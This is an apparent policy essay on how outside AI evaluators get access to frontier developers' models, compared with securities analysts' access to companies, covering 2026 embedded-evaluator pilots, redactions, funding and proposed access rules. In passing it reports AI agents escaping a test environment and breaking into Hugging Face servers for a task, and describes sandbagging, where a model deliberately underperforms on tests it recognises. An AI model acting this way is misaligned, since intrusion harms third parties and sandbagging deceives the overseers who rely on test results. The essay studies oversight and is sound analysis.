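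Companies would probably resist even a list. Bradley and colleagues emailed 557 investor-relations officers to ask for their road-show calendars, and 22 shared them.

Supporters of private meetings argue that they make share prices more accurate because investors trade on what they learn. *Non-Deal Roadshows, Post-Earnings Announcement Drift, & the Implications of Private Meetings* (Howell, 2025) found some support for this. Share prices often keep drifting for weeks after an earnings announcement because investors are slow to absorb the news. The drift was smaller when a company had held a road show in the month before the announcement, perhaps because investors who had met the executives understood the results sooner.

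Accurate prices benefit everyone who trades later, but whoever trades with the better-informed fund loses money. If a fund correctly concludes from a meeting that a $50 share is worth $52 and buys it at $50, the seller loses $2. Publishing what the executives said could have corrected the price without that loss. The argument for privacy is therefore strongest where publication would prevent the conversation, as it might with a fund manager who has spent months on a theory and wants to test it on the chief executive. It is weaker for a question about how much cash the company has, which the company could answer in a press release.

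## How AI evaluators depend on developers for access

If a company's executives refuse to meet an analyst, the analyst can still read the company's filings and publish a forecast. AI evaluators, outside organizations that test a developer's models or assess its safety practices, often have no comparable alternative. Before a developer releases a model, nobody outside the company can use it without permission. Unless a law requires otherwise, the developer decides who may test the model, for how long, and what they may publish about it.

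In September 2026 two AI developers, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with about the same access as employees. The agreements that followed are the most detailed evidence so far of what access evaluators can get by asking.

### What an evaluator needs

An evaluator first needs access to the model, preferably in more than one version. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and evaluators can learn little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards. They therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request. Suppose an evaluator asks both versions 100 hard questions about growing viruses. The public version refuses 80 and answers 15 correctly, while the helpful-only version answers 70 correctly, and only the second score measures the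 model's knowledge.

Evaluators also want to read the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that this text can reveal sandbagging, in which a model recognizes a test and deliberately does badly on it. Evaluators who see only the answers may mistake sandbagging for ignorance.

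Internal documents and conversations with staff help an evaluator decide where to look. A developer's own test results may show which dangers it has already checked, and its engineers know which tests they don't trust. Evaluators also need enough time to design tests, fix the ones that don't work and run them again.

Even good access to a finished model may come too late. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deceptive behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Much of this debate stems from one such incident. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging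 Face, a site where developers share models, to get information they needed for a task. Apollo argues that no test of the final version could have caught this.

### How much access evaluators have had

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the public reports of developers and evaluators. Evaluators got anywhere from no time to more than 20 business days before a release. Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

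The paper proposes three access levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: the evaluator asks questions and reads the output, sometimes including the chain of thought | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: the evaluator also sees some of the model's internal numbers | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
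| AL3 | White-box: the evaluator sees all of the internals and can retrain the model | Comprehensive | A very large jump, or a release decision that depends on the results |

Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of choosing the right answer to a multiple-choice question. An evaluator with black-box access who asks the question 20 times should expect about six right answers, but could easily get four or eight and estimate the chance at 20 or 40 percent. An evaluator with grey-box access can see the probabilities inside the model and read off the 30 percent directly. This advantage matters most when time is short and the developer limits the number of questions.

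Giving evaluators more access also creates risks and work for developers. An evaluator could leak trade secrets, carry know-how from one developer to another, or misuse a model without safeguards, and company staff have to supervise the evaluators. Charnock and colleagues think that developers can mostly manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms. But the risks are real, so a developer always has a respectable reason to refuse access. An outsider can't easily tell whether it refused to protect a secret or to avoid embarrassment, just as analysts could not tell whether an executive who ignored their calls was busy or angry.

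*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examined 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish to describe a new model and its tests. Developers had carried out 68 percent of the 519 cited evaluations that the study could trace, leaving about 166, or roughly two per card, for everyone else. The same outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and some received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. The rest of the funding came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The study relied on what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may have missed some of these connections.

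### What evaluators agreed to before 2026

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. Under those terms, an evaluator needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing. Confidential information included the output of unreleased models and any work the evaluator had produced with them. The contract terms were also confidential, so an evaluator who left something out of a report might not have been free to explain why.

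OpenAI said that it reviewed evaluators' publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it named several that had been published after review. It offered to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, though some declined. No payment depended on the results, which rules out the crudest form of influence, but an evaluator who wants another contract may still hesitate to embarrass the developer.

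### The pledges of September 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators in an essay that September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge of "employee-like access" on September 12. Both companies also pledged under a White House accord to work with independent evaluators or auditors.

On September 18, Anthropic announced its first partner, Accenture, a consulting company that helps businesses and governments use AI. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said each company was expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. It acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

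Four days later, OpenAI set out what it wanted from outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles included time for it to fix problems before an assessor published them. This delay is sensible if the finding would help an attacker, but it is harder to justify if the finding is that the company broke a promise, since publishing that endangers nobody.

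On October 15 Anthropic said it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models. Six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace at Anthropic. They could publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

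METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the outset that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence. Professional investors could ignore an analyst's rating and use the details in the report, but readers of METR's assessment got the judgment without most of the details behind it.

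### OpenAI's four pilots

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, had published its terms three days earlier in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo set out its own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in posts that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares Transluce's and Apollo's terms with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

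| Term | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks | Not given |
| Pay | Not given | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | Not given |
| Staff and topics | Six people; four agreed questions about whether models subvert controls | OpenAI approves each person and decides on requests for more access; the topic is its own alignment tests | Six people; METR's risk assessments |
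| Contact with employees | Pre-approved employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else | Not given | Employee-like access |
| Redactions | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information | Anthropic may redact any non-public information |
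| Right to describe limits | Yes | Yes, including which requests OpenAI declined | Yes, including whether findings depended on redacted evidence |
| Results on unreleased models | Not given | Transluce may not publish them | Not given |

METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misbehavior during the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is there mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers find and fix problems, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought this looked a lot like contract work.

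Evaluators' right to describe the limits on their access is the clearest improvement on the 2025 contracts. If Transluce asks for the records of ten training runs and gets three, it can now publish that fact, and readers can decide how much to trust a favorable conclusion. Analysts whom companies cut off from management in the 1990s had no customary place to report it, and few did.

The ban on publishing results about unreleased models has the opposite effect. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. If it finds that this model behaves worse than the ones on sale, it can't say so in its public report. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside the company's management will read them and decide whether to act.

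Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. There is a fair reason for the rule, since an employee can be wrong about a project they know only from gossip. But it also means that a company can keep an accurate but unwelcome remark out of a report by withholding confirmation, unless other evidence proves it.

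### Objections to the pilots

Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees tell evaluators what they are missing.

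Her point about employees is the more serious one. An evaluator can ask for the documents it knows about, but someone has to tell it about the others. The rule on pre-approved employees somewhat resembles the chaperone requirement in the Global Settlement, but the chaperone protected analysts from bankers who wanted to influence them. OpenAI, the company being assessed, has to be told about the conversation, which may especially discourage employees who have something awkward to report.

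OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Transluce expects a second assessment in early 2027 with broader access, though the details are not final.

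Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots, since nobody had forced OpenAI to run them and the partners were credible, but concluded, it seems rightly, that they did not meet Altman's commitment. They also show how little a voluntary pledge binds the company that makes it, since OpenAI could still decide in November what to provide after Altman had promised employee-like access in September.

### Three dismissals

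On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, reports that the company had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR when OpenAI asked it to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager.

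In a joint letter on October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Wang said the company's stated reason for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. According to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

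OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust and said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It has not disclosed the specific violations, so an outsider can't judge who is right. The company may have had good grounds, since someone who works closely with an outside investigator has many chances to share too much.

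The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but METR was still among the four assessors in November. The dismissal may have a more lasting effect on employees. Whatever the true reason for it, an engineer who has read Korbak's account has cause to be careful about answering an evaluator's questions. A company angry with an analyst can stop taking the analyst's calls, but an evaluator can also lose information because employees are worried about their jobs.

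### How evaluators differ from analysts

Evaluators have less money at stake with the companies they judge than the banks of the 1990s did, and none earns close to the banking fees that Salomon collected from the companies Jack Grubman covered. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement, meaning that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

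Two of the arrangements are closer to an affiliated analyst's position. Accenture earns money by helping clients use AI, so it has reason to stay on good terms with the companies that make it. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but any evaluator that a developer might buy has something to gain from the developer's good opinion. Horton, Serafeim and Wu found a similar effect on a smaller scale among analysts who covered banks that might hire them.

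Evaluators also have no equivalent of the buy-side institutional investors who could punish an analyst for misleading them. People who rely on an evaluator's report, such as the public or a government, usually don't pay for it and may never learn that it was too favorable. Donors could punish misleading evaluators if they cared enough about accuracy, but funding comes from few sources, so an evaluator may answer to only a handful of donors.

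Companies control access in both cases, but being refused it harms an evaluator's work more than an analyst's. An analyst can still use other sources, while an evaluator has to wait for the model's release and can then test only the public version. Charnock and colleagues point out that the public version's safeguards hide what the model is capable of, and that limits on use may keep the evaluator from running enough tests for a reliable result. If the developer never releases the model, the evaluator can't test it at all.

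A developer can also punish one evaluator more easily because there are so few. Altera could not have frozen out all of its analysts without attracting attention. OpenAI chose four assessors, and it doesn't have to explain why it didn't choose a fifth. But the developers have made public promises, and dropping a well-known evaluator after a critical report would look bad. METR's prominence probably protects it better than a new organization would be protected.

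The biggest difference is that analysts' forecasts are easier to check than much of what AI evaluators publish. A company's reported earnings show within months whether a forecast was too high. Some evaluators' findings can be checked too. If an evaluator reports that a model can't complete a certain hacking task, anyone can try the task with the model after its release.

Judgments of risk are much harder to check. Suppose one evaluator puts the chance of a serious accident with a model over the next year at 1 in 1,000, and another puts it at 1 in 20. The chance of a year without one is 99.9 percent under the first estimate and 95 percent under the second, so such a year is only about 5 percent more likely if the first evaluator is right. It would take decades of accident-free years to tell the two estimates apart with any confidence, and developers replace their models within months.

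A statement about risk is hard to prove wrong, so it resembles a buy rating more than an earnings forecast. Analysts with banking ties were most generous in the claims that readers had the most trouble disproving. If evaluators lean toward developers, the bias would probably appear in their overall conclusions about safety and in the evidence that redactions conceal, rather than in test scores that others can reproduce.

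### Do evaluators soften their findings?

No study appears to have measured whether evaluators soften their findings to keep access. The closest to direct evidence is an evaluator's account of its own conduct. In February and March 2026, METR assessed the internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could not veto the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier agreements. But the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that METR relies on good relationships with companies, and that this affected the exercise's design and some of METR's judgment calls.

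METR let companies leave the project silently and set a fairly high bar for contesting their redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. METR still stood by its conclusions.

Leaving out a weak claim is ordinary good practice, but METR's account doesn't show whether it would have left out an equally weak claim that was favorable to a company. The companies' ability to withdraw silently is more worrying. METR prepared a private report for each company before the company approved the release of its information, so a company could have read an unfavorable report and withdrawn. Analysts created the same kind of gap when they dropped a stock instead of rating it a sell, although they made that choice themselves. Still, readers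 know about METR's concessions only because METR published them, and no bank voluntarily disclosed as much about its analysts in 1999.

However, developers have sometimes continued to work with an evaluator after it published unfavorable findings. When Anthropic asked METR to review part of its February 2026 risk report, METR wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticized the reasoning and pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no". Eight months later Anthropic gave METR more access than before. In late August METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident, which was bad publicity for OpenAI, and OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November.

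These cases make it unlikely that developers cut off every critic, but they don't rule out milder pressure. In the February review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low and disputed only whether the report had proved it, which is easier for a company to accept than disagreement about the risk itself. The cases also come from a single well-known evaluator. An evaluator that lost its access after a harsh report, or never got any, would have had much less to publish.

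A better test would copy Lin and McNichols's paired comparison of analysts, by comparing what evaluators with and without a developer's cooperation concluded about the same model and the same danger. With about two outside evaluations per system card, spread over many dangers, there are probably too few such pairs to learn much yet. An evaluator with access also sees evidence the other doesn't, so a difference between their conclusions could come from better information as well as from a wish to please the developer.

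## Proposals to guarantee AI evaluators equal access

A developer that dislikes an evaluator's reports can choose a different evaluator for its next model. Several groups want to limit that choice. Their goal could be called "equal access", but that term can mean at least three different rules.

Under an equal-treatment rule, a developer that shows something to one evaluator must show it to every qualified evaluator. A right of access would let any qualified evaluator demand to test a model, even if the developer had given no one else access. A no-retaliation rule would bar a developer from withdrawing an evaluator's access because of the evaluator's findings.

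Only equal treatment resembles Regulation FD, which requires a company that tells one analyst something important to tell everyone. The audience would still be smaller, because a model without safeguards, unlike a company's earnings, can't safely be made public. Somebody therefore has to decide which evaluators may see it.

### One developer and three evaluators

Suppose a developer is preparing to release a model. It gives evaluator A the developer's own test results and 20 days with a helpful-only version, and gives evaluator B five days with the public version. Evaluator C had the same access to the previous model as A has now, but wrote a harsh report about it and gets no access this time.

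| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Evaluator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Helpful-only version, test results, 20 days | Public version, 5 days | Nothing |
| Equal treatment | Same as B and C | Same as A and C | Same as A and B, which may be nothing |
| Right of access | At least the legal minimum | At least the legal minimum | At least the legal minimum |
| No retaliation | No change | No change | Its earlier access, if it can prove why it lost it |

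The developer can obey the equal-treatment rule by giving every evaluator the access A has, or by denying access to A too. Regulation FD leaves companies the same choice, but they have other reasons to talk, since they must publish their results anyway and want investors to buy their shares. A developer with no duty to let anyone test its model might decide that keeping one friendly evaluator isn't worth admitting two more. Without a required minimum of access, the rule could reduce testing.

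Equal access would mainly benefit the readers of evaluations. An evaluator, unlike an analyst, loses little when a rival gets the information first, but readers lose if they hear only from the evaluator the developer picked. If two evaluators have seen the same evidence and one calls the model safe while the other disagrees, readers know that the one who disagrees isn't just missing information.

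Evaluators' work also varies more than analysts' work, since analysts all forecast the same earnings. OpenAI expects different assessors to examine different parts of its safety cases (structured arguments that the company is managing a risk adequately), according to Constantin. A biologist testing what a model knows about viruses has little use for records of how the model learned to write code. An equal-access rule would therefore probably have to apply only among evaluators studying the same risk, but a developer could then define risks so narrowly that each had only one evaluator.

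A right of access would help C most, because it doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill or on C's history. But legislators would have to specify which version of the model and which documents an evaluator gets, and for how many days. They could easily set a minimum too low for the next generation of models.

A no-retaliation rule would burden developers less, but an evaluator that lost access would have to prove the developer's motive. Enron's finance chief told Merrill's bankers that research was the reason for excluding them. A more careful company would say that its priorities had changed. The rule might also make developers reluctant to admit a new evaluator that they could not easily drop later. An agreement covering a fixed number of models would avoid much of both problems, because the evaluator would keep its access for that period whatever it published, and nobody would have to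 prove a motive.

### The open letter and the AEF-1 standard

More than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated September 18. They want every company that develops the most advanced models to embed evaluators under five conditions.

An evaluator should be independent, meaning that the company it evaluates does not own or govern it or do other significant business with it, and that no payment depends on its findings. Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on the same day as the letter. Whether Accenture would qualify as independent depends on how much other business the two companies do together.

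One proposal is that evaluators should have access to the same relevant systems, data, tools and physical spaces as the company's senior employees who do comparable work, except for customers' sensitive data. They should also be able to speak candidly and one-on-one with relevant staff. OpenAI's pilots, announced two months after the proposal, fell well short of this.

Companies could ask for redactions only during a limited period, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. They could not ask for redactions just to avoid embarrassment. But intellectual property is a broad category for a company whose training methods are among its most valuable assets. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence, that the evidence could speed up other developers, might well have qualified.

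The signatories want funding that would continue after an unflattering report and protection from retaliatory lawsuits. They also want companies to embed several organizations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.

These conditions would greatly improve the position of an evaluator that a company has already invited. They don't require the company to invite any particular evaluator or to show all evaluators the same things. The developer in the example could meet every condition with A and B and still leave C out.

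The signatories cite AEF-1, the forum's own standard, as an example of terms that deserve wider use. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped write the standard, says it fulfills the section on access partly by assessing versions as close as possible to the one the developer will release, with the same tools and reasoning settings. It has also published its own reports on some of its pre-release tests.

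AEF-1 can bind only the evaluators that adopt it. If one of them turns down a bad offer of access, the developer can look for another evaluator that will accept it. A standard would give evaluators more bargaining power if most of the capable ones refused the same bad terms, which is conceivable in such a small field. The letter lists METR's risk assessment of early 2026 among the standard's early uses. Companies could withdraw from that assessment silently, so the standard evidently allows evaluators to make substantial concessions.

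### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of oversight at each company: internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors to oversee the rest. The two-page accord creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it morally binding.

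In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and to aim for a first meeting of the board committee by January 31, 2027, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord also leaves companies free to decide what counts as an independent assessment. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls, agree to a narrow review of them and then report that they work. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter definitions, but the accord does leave these points open. The developer in the example could satisfy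 it by hiring A.

### Laws, bills and safe harbors

The European Union's AI Act binds developers. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the act. Signatories agree to have independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models, with some exceptions, such as when they can't find qualified ones. They also promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators for their tests or findings, if the evaluators meet certain conditions. But as Charnock and colleagues note, the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

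California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. New York's RAISE Act also relies mainly on what developers publish about their own safety practices, and neither law gives outside evaluators a right to test a model.

Other US proposals would create licensed private inspectors. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026. The bill would require the largest developers to hire licensed "independent verification organizations" to audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot under which the state may approve up to five such organizations. Their certificate would help a company in court but not make it immune. California's SB 813, which would have given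 developers stronger protection from liability, failed.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | In use | Evaluators that adopt it |
| Open letter | Published in September 2026 | Nobody |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Six companies, but not legally |
| EU code of practice | In use | Companies that sign it |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Enacted | Large developers, mainly on disclosure |
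| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House | Nobody yet |
| Connecticut's pilot | Enacted | Organizations that seek approval |

A safe harbor would help a different group, the researchers who test models without asking permission. A company's terms of use may forbid such tests, and a researcher who publishes the results risks a lawsuit. NTIA's *AI system access for researchers and other third parties*, part of a 2024 US government report, records that several commenters proposed shielding AI risk research from liability over intellectual property and other claims. This would protect C if it tested the public version after release, but it would not give C access before then.

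### Leaks, cost and delay

Every additional evaluator is another possible source of leaks. If each had a 1 percent chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 4 percent with four evaluators and about 18 percent with twenty. NTIA mentions that developers can reduce the risk by letting researchers use a model through an interface the developer controls, without handing over the model's components. That works for asking the model questions, but it doesn't protect the internal documents an embedded evaluator reads.

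Some tests also need data about people who never agreed to help. For example, NTIA says that checking whether a system discriminates in its advice on loans might require applicants' personal records. The open letter's exception for customers' data addresses this, but it leaves evaluators unable to answer some questions.

Developers would have to provide staff too. If supporting one evaluator's team takes two engineers for a month, supporting twenty teams would take forty engineers. A release that had to wait for the slowest team could be delayed indefinitely. Developers have so far preferred to decide case by case. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which sets out the practices of the forum's member companies, recommends outside assessments only "where appropriate".

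A cap and a deadline would answer most of this objection. A law could give six evaluators 20 working days of access, all starting together, and fill the places by lottery if 20 evaluators qualified. C would have a 30 percent chance of getting in, the same as everyone else. This would be worse for C than an unlimited right of access but better than letting the developer choose. Evaluators would have to use the time well. According to the UK AI Security Institute, France's AI evaluation institute advises those with limited time and access to work out first which results matter for a decision.

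### Who decides which evaluators qualify

All three rules need a list of qualified evaluators, or at least a way to settle disputes about who belongs on it. If the developer draws up the list, a guarantee of equal access does little, because the developer still chooses who gets access.

Anthropic looks for expertise and independence in its evaluators. The three it has announced, METR, SecureBio and Accenture, are very different organizations, and it is in early discussions with Hugging Face, whose main business is hosting other people's models. Reasonable people could disagree about whether all four meet both criteria. When the company being evaluated decides who qualifies, a critic it rejects can't know whether the stated reason was the real one.

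*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) proposes that national authorities certify or accredit evaluators. The EU has begun work on this. In June 2026, its AI Office invited experts to a workshop on the independence and qualifications of outside evaluators under the code of practice, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

Strict requirements for public accreditation would favor large audit firms, which can handle the paperwork more easily than a university group of five people, though the small group may know more about how models deceive. Loose requirements would let in almost anyone, including organizations that a rival developer or a foreign government set up to learn secrets. An authority could reduce these problems by accrediting evaluators for one kind of test at a time, since a group may be excellent at biology but have no good reason to read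 a company's security plans.

### Developers might write less down

If evaluators can read whatever a developer's employees write, the employees may write less. An engineer who now emails colleagues that a test looks unreliable might say so in person instead. The company would lose a useful record, and the evaluator would find only carefully worded documents. An equal-treatment rule adds to the incentive to keep concerns out of writing, because any document a friendly evaluator sees would also go to critical ones.

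Regulation FD didn't reduce companies' public announcements, but the emails Spitzer obtained are perhaps a better guide to how outside access would affect internal notes. Blodget and Grubman wrote down their real opinions when they didn't expect outsiders to read them, and after 2002 bankers and analysts had reason to be more careful.

A law could require developers to keep certain records, such as the results of every safety test and the model version tested, but it can't force engineers to write down their doubts. This is a good reason to let evaluators talk privately with staff as well as see documents.

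### What evaluators need to keep secret

Evaluators normally get access to the company and not the reverse, but Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators need privacy from developers too. Their main example is a held-out test set, whose questions the developer must not see in advance.

Suppose an evaluator has 100 dangerous requests, and a model would comply with 30 of them. The developer sees 50 of the requests and trains the model to refuse only those. If the 30 failures were evenly split between the requests the developer saw and the rest, the measured failure rate falls from 30 to about 15 percent. A criminal whose request wasn't among those 50 gets the same help as before. The developer may not have meant to cheat, since an engineer who sees a failure will naturally want to fix it.

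An evaluator that runs its test questions on the developer's computers may expose those questions to the developer. A right of access would lead to more tests being run there, so it would need rules on what the developer may record and reuse.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments. In principle, such an environment can run the evaluator's questions on the developer's model without either side seeing the other's input. This setup suits a fixed set of questions whose answers can be reported as scores. It can't hide what an embedded evaluator is looking for, because employees will learn that from the questions the evaluator asks them.

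Evaluators also have to keep some things from the public. Canada's AI safety institute favors as much transparency as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but would withhold material on weapons, cyberattacks and ways around a model's safeguards. In its summary, the UK AI Security Institute calls this "selective disclosure", the same term securities regulators use for the practice Regulation FD forbids.

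### Access and evidence

An evaluator could have all the access it asked for and still not produce a credible report. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure that the access companies have promised leads to useful results.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading an evaluation as scientists read a paper, by checking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. For example, a model's refusals support a claim about how one version answers such requests under certain settings, but not a claim that it can't help. Access to the company's engineers wouldn't by itself change which claims the refusals support.

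In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that much of the talk about verifying and auditing is premature. Companies don't usually make structured claims about risk that someone could check. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control, and a good score on a behavioral test may only mean that training taught the system to game the test. Auditing a model's safety also takes much more judgment than auditing accounts, which can be compared with common accounting rules.

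OpenAI's principles for assessors could help with part of this problem. According to Constantin, they define a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that can be tested against evidence and comes with stated conditions and limits. If developers published such claims before an evaluation, evaluators would at least have something definite to confirm or reject.

Cotra argues more broadly that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgment. Opacity also limits what equal access can achieve. If ten evaluators see the same evidence but the developer redacts it from all their reports, readers get ten opinions instead of one, which helps, particularly if the evaluators disagree, but they still can't tell which evaluators reasoned well. A rule against excessive redaction might therefore do more for the public than one admitting six more evaluators.

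### Letting someone else choose and pay

Equal access is meant to prevent favoritism by letting in more evaluators. Another approach is to let in only one or a few, chosen by someone other than the developer. In the 2003 settlement, independent consultants chose the outside research that banks had to buy. A regulator or a court could similarly assign an evaluator to each new model and bill the developer. The evaluator would not have to please the developer to get another contract, though it would still need the developer's staff to cooperate.

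Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pool money in an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring in the founding members and provide the first capital. An evaluator that offended one company would keep its funding as long as the fund's managers supported it. But the forum belongs to the companies that the evaluators judge, so the plan would work only if the fund's managers were independent of the forum. Money from the fund also can't make a developer give an evaluator access.

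A government can test models itself. According to the consultancy EY, several leading developers agreed in May 2026 to give a testing center in the US Commerce Department access to their models before release, and an executive order the next month formalized the opportunity for such reviews. Both arrangements are voluntary. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House finalized a framework for the tests in August but disclosed neither the document nor the measures it would use.

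A government agency doesn't need a developer's fees, and Congress could give it the power to demand access. It also knows things about weapons and cyberattacks that private evaluators may not. But it is vulnerable to political pressure. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials had asked staff at the center to report informally to a White House office, although the center is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. An administration that wants American companies to win the AI race has its own reasons to prefer favorable evaluations.

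Licensed private verifiers, as in the FRONTIER Act, would know more about the technology than most agencies and would compete with one another. Supporters expect this competition to raise technical standards. LawAI objects that under the current proposals the developer would typically choose and pay the verifier. A verifier known to be strict might then lose customers to a more lenient one, much as banks once promised favorable research to win underwriting business.

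LawAI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer loses its own money if it underestimates a risk. If a possible accident would cost $1 billion, an insurer that puts its chance at 1 in 1,000 a year needs a premium of about $1 million to cover the expected loss. At 1 in 20, it needs $50 million. A mistake of that size could be very expensive, so the insurer has a strong reason to examine the risk closely. It could refuse to insure a developer that wouldn't let its inspectors in, and a developer that needed the policy would have to take a request for access seriously.

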